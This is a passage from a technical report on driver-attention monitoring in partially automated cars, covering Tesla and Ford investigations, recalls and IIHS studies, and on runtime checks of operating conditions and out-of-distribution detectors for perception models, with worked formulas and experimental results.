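
### Philadelphia: a phone that looked like the road

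The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before her crash. Throughout the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her gaze as directed at the windscreen, with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. Only the object's lower edge is visible.

The NTSB thought the object was probably a phone and tested whether the monitor would have detected it. Investigators sat a driver in a parked Mach-E and matched his position to the image as closely as they could. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, the system correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments. When he looked at a phone held there, it recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways.

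This happened mostly because of where the phone and the camera were. The phone was between the driver's eyes and the road, so he looked in nearly the same direction to see either. The camera sat lower down, facing the driver, and could not see the phone blocking his view above the wheel. The car needs to recognise the phone or the way the driver is holding it, or to have a camera somewhere else, because a more accurate estimate of gaze direction would not necessarily fix the problem.

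The test used one driver, three inches taller than the woman in the crash, in a stationary car. It shows that she could have used her phone without setting off an alert, but it cannot prove that she was reading it. She had also been drinking, and an impaired driver can look straight at a hazard and still react too late. The NTSB treated impairment, probable phone use and speeding as factors that may have worked together.

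Requiring hands on the wheel might not have helped, because the driver's forearms appeared to be resting on it and a torque sensor might have registered that as steering.

### Autopilot crashes with time to react

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation covered many more crashes than the Ford investigations, which looked at two drivers in detail, but it covered them less thoroughly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They studied 446 closely, using video and vehicle data where available, and relied mainly on Tesla's accounts and files for the other 510.

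NHTSA set aside about half of the 956 crashes because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or the crash turned out to be unrelated. The rest included 211 frontal collisions, 13 of them fatal. For 109 of these collisions, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and for less than two seconds in only eight.

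In the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all.

These numbers don't measure how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, because they come only from crashes. Drivers without automation also hit things they had time to see, and NHTSA gave no comparable figure for them. NHTSA's more telling finding is that the drivers crashed while meeting the engagement requirements that Tesla's system monitored.

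NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with permissive operation. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering, then switched its automatic steering off if the driver persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It also contributed to crashes in which drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering, because the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of the 55 such cases NHTSA studied closely, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

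### The recall of two million Teslas

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars in the United States. Its filing accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla nevertheless told the agency that it did not agree with its analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. The remedy was a software update that owners received over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists its five parts:

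- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is less likely to think that it is still steering.
- The car became stricter about attention when approaching traffic lights and other controls off the motorway.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot engaged.
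- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. The limit was three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text became larger and moved higher up the screen.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The completion rate does not show whether drivers became more attentive.

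Within months, on 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a query, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy was adequate. The opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering.

Twenty crashes among roughly two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since it could have prevented many others. The agency also objected to the design. Its test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began with the cabin camera covered. The single-pull setting was off in cars that received the update in the field, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows engagement, and had released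 other relevant updates outside the recall.

In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for counts of warnings and suspensions. With those figures and matching crash data, the agency could compare crash rates before and after the update, though changes in weather, the mix of drivers and Tesla's other software would complicate the comparison. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision closing the query.

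The query also leaves out Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Since 2024, this system has relied mainly on the cabin camera to monitor drivers, without regularly prompting them to apply force to the wheel while the camera can see their eyes. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. That would run counter to Euro NCAP's criteria, which specifically include phone use.

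In September 2026, a House Democrat urged NHTSA to act against misuse of both Tesla systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Tesla can change its monitoring with any software update, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in Level 2 cars. Its tests check whether a system detects covered or averted eyes, a phone-like object in the driver's hand, and attempts to fake a hand on the wheel. Its first ratings, in March 2024, gave 11 of 14 systems the lowest grade, "poor", and none the highest. BlueCruise was among the 11, which qualifies the NTSB's remark that the IIHS rated it favourably against its rivals.

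Reminders change what drivers do. Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS (2025) followed people driving a Tesla that checked for hands on the wheel. The drivers set off a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every two and three-quarter minutes at 70 mph. As they got used to the system, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the time of the warnings. They had learned how to stop the warnings, which takes less effort than watching the road.

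Better automation can make inattention worse. Reagan and colleagues (2025), whom the NTSB also cites, found that one carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, led drivers to do considerably more things unrelated to driving than its earlier system did.

Drivers' beliefs about their cars matter too. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. A monitor that suits one maker's customers may therefore be too lenient for another's.

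### How strict the alerts should be

Stricter alerts annoy drivers, especially when they are already watching the road, and some will stop using the system or look for ways around the monitor. Frequent false alerts may also teach drivers to respond without thinking. Even a careful driver could in principle accumulate many glances away from the windscreen by checking mirrors and side windows in heavy traffic.

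The evidence that Level 2 systems prevent many crashes is weak, so the risk that irritated drivers will switch them off is not a strong objection to monitoring. Cicchino of the IIHS (2024) compared crash rates in cars with and without partial automation and found little sign of a benefit beyond that of other crash-avoidance features. A driver who switches the system off probably loses more convenience than safety, and having to steer again gives him a reason to look at the road.

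The limits of human vigilance, which the NTSB stressed after the Mountain View crash, are a harder problem. An alert can make a driver look back at the road, but it cannot keep him attentive for the next half hour. The NTSB therefore wants makers to improve driver monitoring and to design systems that keep drivers involved. One way to keep them involved is to have the driver and the system share the steering. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that a system that yields more easily to the driver's steering holds the middle of the lane less precisely but keeps the driver more engaged. This approach does not work in the hands-free modes that Ford and others sell.

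Requiring two seconds of forward gaze to reset the timer should add few unwanted alerts for a driver who is mostly watching the road, and it would catch many of the glance patterns that Ford's 0.2-second rule missed. Shortening the limit for a single look away from five seconds to three would interrupt more people, but it would also alert a distracted driver two seconds sooner. In 2026 the NTSB asked Ford to make its system count repeated short looks away, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and time its alerts to keep looks away short.

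Displacement also depends on whether monitoring continues when the automation is off. The Mach-E's camera checks for distraction only while BlueCruise is engaged, so a driver can switch to manual driving and pick up the phone again without getting alerts. Since July 2026 the European Union has required all new cars to track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction in manual driving as well, which removes much of the incentive to switch.

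## Detecting that conditions have changed during use

A car can leave its ODD without the driver doing anything, such as when fog forms, rain collects on the road, or snow covers a camera. A road geofence does not detect these changes, and a driver monitoring system covers only the driver. Engineers therefore need a runtime monitor that compares current conditions with the written ODD throughout the drive.

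### Turning a written limit into a running check

Software can't use terms such as "heavy rain" until they are expressed as quantities. A European Commission draft on driverless urban shuttles (2021) lists a minimum range of vision in fog, a maximum rainfall under an official definition, a maximum depth of standing water, and limits for snowfall, wind, brightness and temperature.

One way to choose the conditions is to work backwards from an accident. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and list the events that could lead to it. They then trace each event to quantities a sensor could measure, including fog, rain, light, sun angle and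 the car's speed, and divide each quantity into bands. The worst of their five fog bands covers visibility below 60 metres, and rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour.

Each condition also needs a data source, and the obvious sources all have weaknesses.

| Condition | Possible source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Distance at which the cameras still pick out lane markings and vehicles | An empty, unmarked road gives the software nothing to measure against |
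| Road wetness | Wheel slip, wiper setting or a weather service | Wheel slip reveals poor grip only once the tyres are losing it, and a forecast covers a wide area |
| Sensor blockage | Parts of the image that stay blurred or unchanged while the car moves | A dark road can resemble a covered lens |

The limit has to allow for measurement error. If a system needs 150 metres of visibility and its estimate can be wrong by 20 metres either way, the software should act once the estimate drops below 170. This keeps the software from failing to act when visibility is too low, but it can block the system unnecessarily when the true visibility is between 150 and 190 metres.

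Spray from a passing lorry can spoil the readings for about a second, so the software should usually wait to see whether a bad reading persists. It also needs a stricter limit for re-entering the ODD than for leaving it. With a single limit, visibility hovering around 150 metres could switch the system off and on every few seconds. The rule below uses invented limits.

```
every tenth of a second:
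    vis = visibility estimate - error margin            (metres)
    wet = water depth estimate + error margin           (millimetres)
    blk = blocked share of camera view + error margin   (per cent)

    bad  = vis < 150 or wet > 1.0 or blk > 10 or any reading is missing
    good = vis > 200 and wet < 0.6 and blk < 5 and no reading is missing

    if state is INSIDE:
        if bad for 2 seconds, or vis < 60, or blk > 50:
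            state = OUTSIDE
            start the response
    otherwise, if good for 30 seconds:
        state = INSIDE
        let the driver switch the system on again
```

The car stays in its current driving mode when conditions fall between the two sets of limits. At 170 metres, a car that is steering itself continues to do so, and one that has handed control to the driver stays in manual driving. The wait is much longer for re-entry because leaving late can be dangerous, while returning late is only inconvenient. A missing reading counts as bad because a dead sensor would otherwise be treated as clear weather.

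### What the car can do at the limit

The simplest response is to prevent the system from being activated. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated driving systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver must not be able to activate such a system if it can no longer meet the regulation's requirements. The system must also check itself continuously. The regulation gives the example of confirming, after the car starts, that the sensors have detected at least one object as far away as their declared range. A dirty sensor could fail that test before the system takes over driving.

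If the system is already driving, it may be enough to slow down. UNECE distinguishes the top speed that the manufacturer declares for ideal conditions from a lower maximum that the system selects according to the weather and the state of its sensors. At that lower maximum, the car must still be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. If the sensors can detect an obstacle 50 metres away, the system takes half a second to react, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from 72 km/h. If a wet road cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the safe speed falls to about 57 km/h. The safe speed therefore depends on visibility and wetness together, but the pseudocode above tests them separately.

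The next response is a takeover request, which UNECE calls a transition demand. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something other than driving must switch off as soon as the request begins. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a stop in the safest place it can reach.

When a Level 2 system reaches its limit, it only warns the driver and stops assisting. BlueCruise can brake for an unresponsive driver, but the driver's gaze triggers this, not the weather. Level 3 cars need the manoeuvre for drivers who ignore the request to take over, and Level 4 cars must be able to reach a safe state without asking anyone to take over.

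The global rules adopted in June 2026 make a similar distinction, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. A system that relies on a person as its fallback must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

A minimum risk manoeuvre still carries risk. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog becomes an obstacle like the one the Ford hit in San Antonio. UNECE allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach a hard shoulder, but there may be no hard shoulder or no gap in the traffic. False alarms at Levels 3 and 4 can therefore be dangerous, because they can trigger the manoeuvre unnecessarily.

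### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car gives its driver 10 seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres in those 10 seconds. If the system first detects a fog bank 150 metres ahead, the car reaches the fog in 4.2 seconds, less than half the time the driver needs. Waiting two seconds to confirm the reading would use 72 of those 150 metres and leave the driver 2.2 seconds. The driver would have the full 10 seconds before reaching the fog only if the car were travelling at 54 km/h or less.

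The car also needs room to stop if the driver never responds. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 metres per second squared takes about 130 metres, so the whole sequence needs around 490 metres:

**distance needed = speed × handover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

A map can give an automated car advance notice of a motorway exit, which UNECE classes as a planned event. UNECE classes bad weather, roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck as unplanned events, which the car may detect much later.

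For these, Regulation 157 requires the system to keep driving, adapt its speed to the weather and be able to stop for a blocked lane, without depending on the driver to take over before the car reaches the problem. At 130 km/h, a car that detects a blocked lane 150 metres ahead can stop in time if it begins braking at 5 metres per second squared within about half a second. Waiting two seconds would leave it too little room to stop, so a rule that suits gradual changes in weather would be too slow for obstacles.

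In the fog example, the handover would finish inside the fog. A maker therefore has to test the system in conditions slightly worse than its exit limit and show that it can cope with them for several seconds. Otherwise, the car will rely on untested behaviour before the driver is ready to take over.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when visibility has become too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this system works.

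NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the count had reached nine, including one fatal crash and another that caused an injury, when the preliminary stage ended in March 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

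NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it says covers about 3.2 million cars and will include six more incidents. This step is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

A camera-only system must use the same images to detect what is on the road and to judge whether its cameras can be trusted. When glare hides a car ahead, the image may show no sign that anything is missing. Radar would provide a second reading to compare with the first, although it also produces false alarms. NHTSA has not concluded that dropping radar caused the crashes, but it has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us".

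Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In April 2025, Tesla announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the monitor update or which cars had it.

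Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a crash rate, and the count may be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Tesla has asked for confidentiality. Its request for one set of answers in 2025 covered the entire response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

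NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks for figures that would show how well the monitor works. These include the time from when an obscured area comes into view to when the system recognises it, and the times from recognition to the alert and to disengagement. The request also covers the monitor's thresholds, its counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and a list of the conditions it cannot recognise.

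Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, but a quieter alert is also easier to miss. NHTSA has asked for any studies behind the decision. It has also asked whether changes intended to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real hazards.

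The letter also quotes Tesla's statement on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's written statement that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when fog appears. The statements are also hard to reconcile with a monitor meant to detect conditions that the system cannot handle.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, alerts and false alarms. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall.

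### Snow on the cameras

A second Tesla investigation involved the same weakness at walking pace. Actually Smart Summon is a Level 2 function that lets an owner use a phone to call the car across a car park. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among millions of sessions. Nobody was hurt, and most of the collisions were with parking gates, bollards and neighbouring cars.

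In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and each car drove into a parked vehicle. Human supervision also failed. Each owner had started the manoeuvre moments earlier, and the obstruction was visible in the video on their phone, but neither stopped the car.

Tesla released four software updates in January 2025 to improve the detection of blocked cameras. Two of them were meant to reduce how often the software missed blockages from snow or condensation. Two later updates dealt with gates and other objects. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, but noted that closing it did not mean that no defect existed. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that Tesla did not have to issue a recall. The agency's summary gives no detection rates from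 before and after the updates, so it is unclear how many blockages the software still misses.

A blocked camera is easier to deal with when the car is parked than when it is on a motorway. The parked car can stay where it is until someone wipes the lens, and if the alarm is false, the owner has only had to walk across the car park.

### Conditions that are hard to state or measure

Glare depends on the sun's height, the road's direction, how wet the road is and how dirty the windscreen is. An engineer can set a limit for each, but the dangerous combinations are harder to list.

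A car can also be within every written limit while its model is unprepared for what the cameras record. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is within the detector's operational design domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the model may not have learned it because few training images show it. Engineers cannot find that gap with rules about weather and light, so they also use statistical detectors.

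The data a rule relies on may also be wrong. Hodge and colleagues mention a temperature module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. If the module instead used Fahrenheit and the system expected Celsius, a reading of 30 °F, just below freezing, would be treated as 30 °C, a hot day, and a rule about ice would not trigger.

### Deriving the limits from data

Instead of asking experts to write down every combination, engineers can derive the boundary from records of conditions that they have already accepted as part of the ODD. Christensen and colleagues treat each such record as a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed and visibility. Each point gets a score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance, following a bell curve. For any new set of conditions, the method combines the scores from all the points:

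**affinity = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × … × (1 − score N)**

If two nearby points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give almost nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The conditions count as inside the ODD if the affinity reaches a threshold. Engineers decide what share of acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then set the threshold using accepted records that they held back. If a record known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the curves that contribute most to its score until the score is low enough.

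Suppose a maker has data on fast driving in clear air and slow driving in fog. Separate limits on speed and visibility would also permit fast driving in fog. The data-derived boundary would exclude it, because no accepted record is close to that combination.

Someone still has to judge which conditions were acceptable, and the boundary can include only quantities that were logged, so it leaves out the sun's angle if nobody recorded it. Christensen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its rates of misses and false blocks on the road are unknown.

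Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their valet-parking limits by running simulations and using a decision tree to learn which combinations of light, fog, sun angle, speed and rain are safe. The tree produces if-then rules that people can read, which makes it easier to find mistakes such as the one in their published example. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule places any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the operational design domain, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it as long as rain stays below a set level. The two rules therefore contradict each other at 60 km/h in dry weather.

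## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Statistical detectors look for images that meet every written rule but are unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because of an unusual vehicle or a new camera. Engineers fit the detector to the training examples, and it then scores how unfamiliar each new input is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system discards the model's answer and falls back as it would in bad weather.

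### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors reuse numbers the model already produces. An image classifier converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and then converts the features into one number for each class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the model's answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the common detectors into those that use logits and those that use features.

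The simplest logit score is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

**probability of class k = exp(zₖ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))**

The detector takes the highest probability the model assigns to any class and rejects the input if that probability is too low. The reasoning is that a model should not assign a high probability to any class when the input shows a kind of object it was not trained on.

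The energy score uses the same sum but skips the division:

**energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))**

Energy is low when at least one logit is large, so the detector rejects inputs with high energy. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives one photograph logits of 6 for cat and 3 for dog, and another logits of 1 and −2. The gap between the logits is 3 both times, so softmax puts the probability of a cat at 95 per cent for each. The energies are −6.05 and −1.05, which makes the second photograph look much less familiar. Softmax loses this information because it depends only on the differences between logits.

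Feature scores measure how far the input's features, h, lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis score compares h with the average features μ of each class:

**Mahalanobis score = smallest value, over all classes, of (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)**

C is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features normally vary, separately and together. Dividing by it expresses the distance in units of normal variation. If two unrelated features typically vary by 1 and by 10, a difference of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while a difference of 5 in the second adds only 0.25.

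The nearest-neighbour score needs no class averages:

**nearest-neighbour score = distance from h to the k-th closest training example**

The developer chooses k beforehand. The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single oval cluster. This score also suits classes that form several clusters, such as cars seen from the front and from the side, but it requires the system to store the features of many training examples.

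### Choosing a threshold

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs it rejects by mistake. Making the detector stricter raises both rates.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

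A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a developer needs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 96 per cent would catch about 80 per cent of unfamiliar inputs at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. To catch 95 per cent at the same false positive rate, a detector would need an AUROC of 99 per cent.

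### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor can check three different things, which often get confused.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Is the situation outside the operational design domain (ODD)? | The written limits | The aircraft is five nautical miles from the runway, and the limit is three |
| Is the input out of distribution? | The training data | The image is brighter than almost any training image |
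| Is the input out of model scope? | The particular model | The model marks a taxiway as the runway |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor is meant to catch a model's wrong answers, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. Engineers use this approach because they expect a model to do well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others, but both expectations can be wrong.

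In one example, a network recognised a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of four, which made it much brighter than an ordinary training image. A detector that rejected this photograph would have discarded a correct answer. The same network misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog from the standard test set. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would be expected to accept that photograph, because it resembles the training data.

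The boundary of the training distribution is also partly a matter of choice. When the researchers doubled the brightness of the images, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. Someone has to decide whether images that the network still gets right four times out of five are outside the distribution, and that is less clear-cut than whether the network is right about a labelled image.

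Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They could simulate one because they knew which test images they had altered or taken from other datasets. Across 18 experiments with objects from new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the model's errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

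Still, there is a case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs even when the model happens to get them right, because using a model outside the conditions it was tested in is risky. A developer can measure errors only on labelled data, and so doesn't know how accurate the model is on kinds of input that the tests did not include. The model may have recognised a cat in one very bright image, but its accuracy at that brightness was only 38 per cent.

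### Three monitors for a runway detector

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues tested one monitor for each of the three questions. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone, which runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. Within the cone, the aircraft must descend at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, stay within 4 degrees of the centreline, and meet limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The researchers removed the 36 per cent of training images that fell outside the cone, then trained the model on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others.

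The model was a small version of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects. A predicted box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two covered. An image with even one missing or false box counted as an error.

The monitors worked in series:

1. The ODD monitor read the aircraft's position and angles from the data attached to each image and rejected images from outside the cone.
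2. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are). It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
3. The out-of-model-scope monitor worked after the model had run. The researchers had grouped the logits from correct detections in training and recorded the range of values in each group. The monitor rejected a detection whose logits fell outside all of these ranges.

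For the last monitor, they left out training detections that the model had got wrong. Guérin and colleagues had found that this raised the share of errors a similar monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training or validation data. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The last, calculated from them, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

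| Monitors | Safety gain (errors rejected) | Residual hazard (errors accepted) | Availability cost (correct readings rejected) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out of distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out of model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD + distribution | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
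| ODD + model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Distribution + model scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of all images and removed 9.7 percentage points of error. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2 points. The model was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that passed all three monitors, down from 20.2 per cent without any monitor.

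The out-of-model-scope monitor was the best at rejecting inputs that the model got wrong. These made up about 38 per cent of its rejections, compared with 22 per cent for the ODD monitor and 21 per cent for the out-of-distribution monitor. Random rejection would be expected to give 20 per cent. The low figure matters less for the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the landing cone. The out-of-distribution monitor was deliberately simple, so its result does not show what a more elaborate one could do.

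For the second test, the researchers corrupted all 2,212 images in 15 ways, using five types of damage at three strengths each. They left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the monitor could not detect the damage. The table gives percentages of all images for damage at the greatest strength, plus one case at medium strength.

| Corruption | Errors with no monitor | Out of distribution: errors rejected | Out of distribution: correct readings rejected | Out of model scope: errors rejected | Out of model scope: correct readings rejected |
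|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur | 40.7 | 28.4 | 43.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected practically every image with full-strength brightness changes, defocus blur or noise. That caught all the errors, but it amounts to switching the system off in those conditions. In heavy fog, the model was still right on about 71 per cent of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. The fog rejections were also correct under the written operational design domain, which requires clear weather.

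The out-of-distribution monitor performed worst on images with medium frosted blur. It rejected 19.4 per cent of them, almost the same as the 19.1 per cent of undamaged images it rejected, while the model's error rate nearly doubled. The blur evidently had little effect on the four properties the monitor measured. The out-of-model-scope monitor, which had done best on undamaged images, also missed most errors on damaged ones, probably because the damage affected the logits it relied on.

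### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are outside the domain, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are outside, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 inside. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct:

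**share of alarms that are correct = (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16**

If only one input in 1,000 is unlike the training data, the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 2 per cent. If 1 per cent of inputs are unlike the training data, the false positive rate would have to be just under 1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

A camera makes the problem worse because it produces so many inputs. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false positive rate of 5 per cent gives 1,800 false alarms in that time. The car could not stop or hand over to the driver that often.

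One way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms close together. Suppose the system responds only when the detector has flagged at least four of the last five frames. If the errors on different frames were independent, the system would respond by mistake about once an hour instead of 1,800 times. It would also catch a run of five unfamiliar frames almost 98 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a single frame. However, waiting for the fourth or fifth unfamiliar frame would delay the response by 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 14 metres in 0.4 seconds.

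Errors on neighbouring frames are rarely independent, however. If an oddly painted lorry causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Suppose every false alarm lasts two seconds, or 20 frames. The 1,800 flagged frames then form 90 runs, and the four-out-of-five rule lets all 90 through. Waiting longer than two seconds would remove them, but it would use up much of the time available for a response. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on continuous recordings. Dario and colleagues judged each runway image separately, so their results do not show how much combining frames would help.

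### What a detector cannot learn

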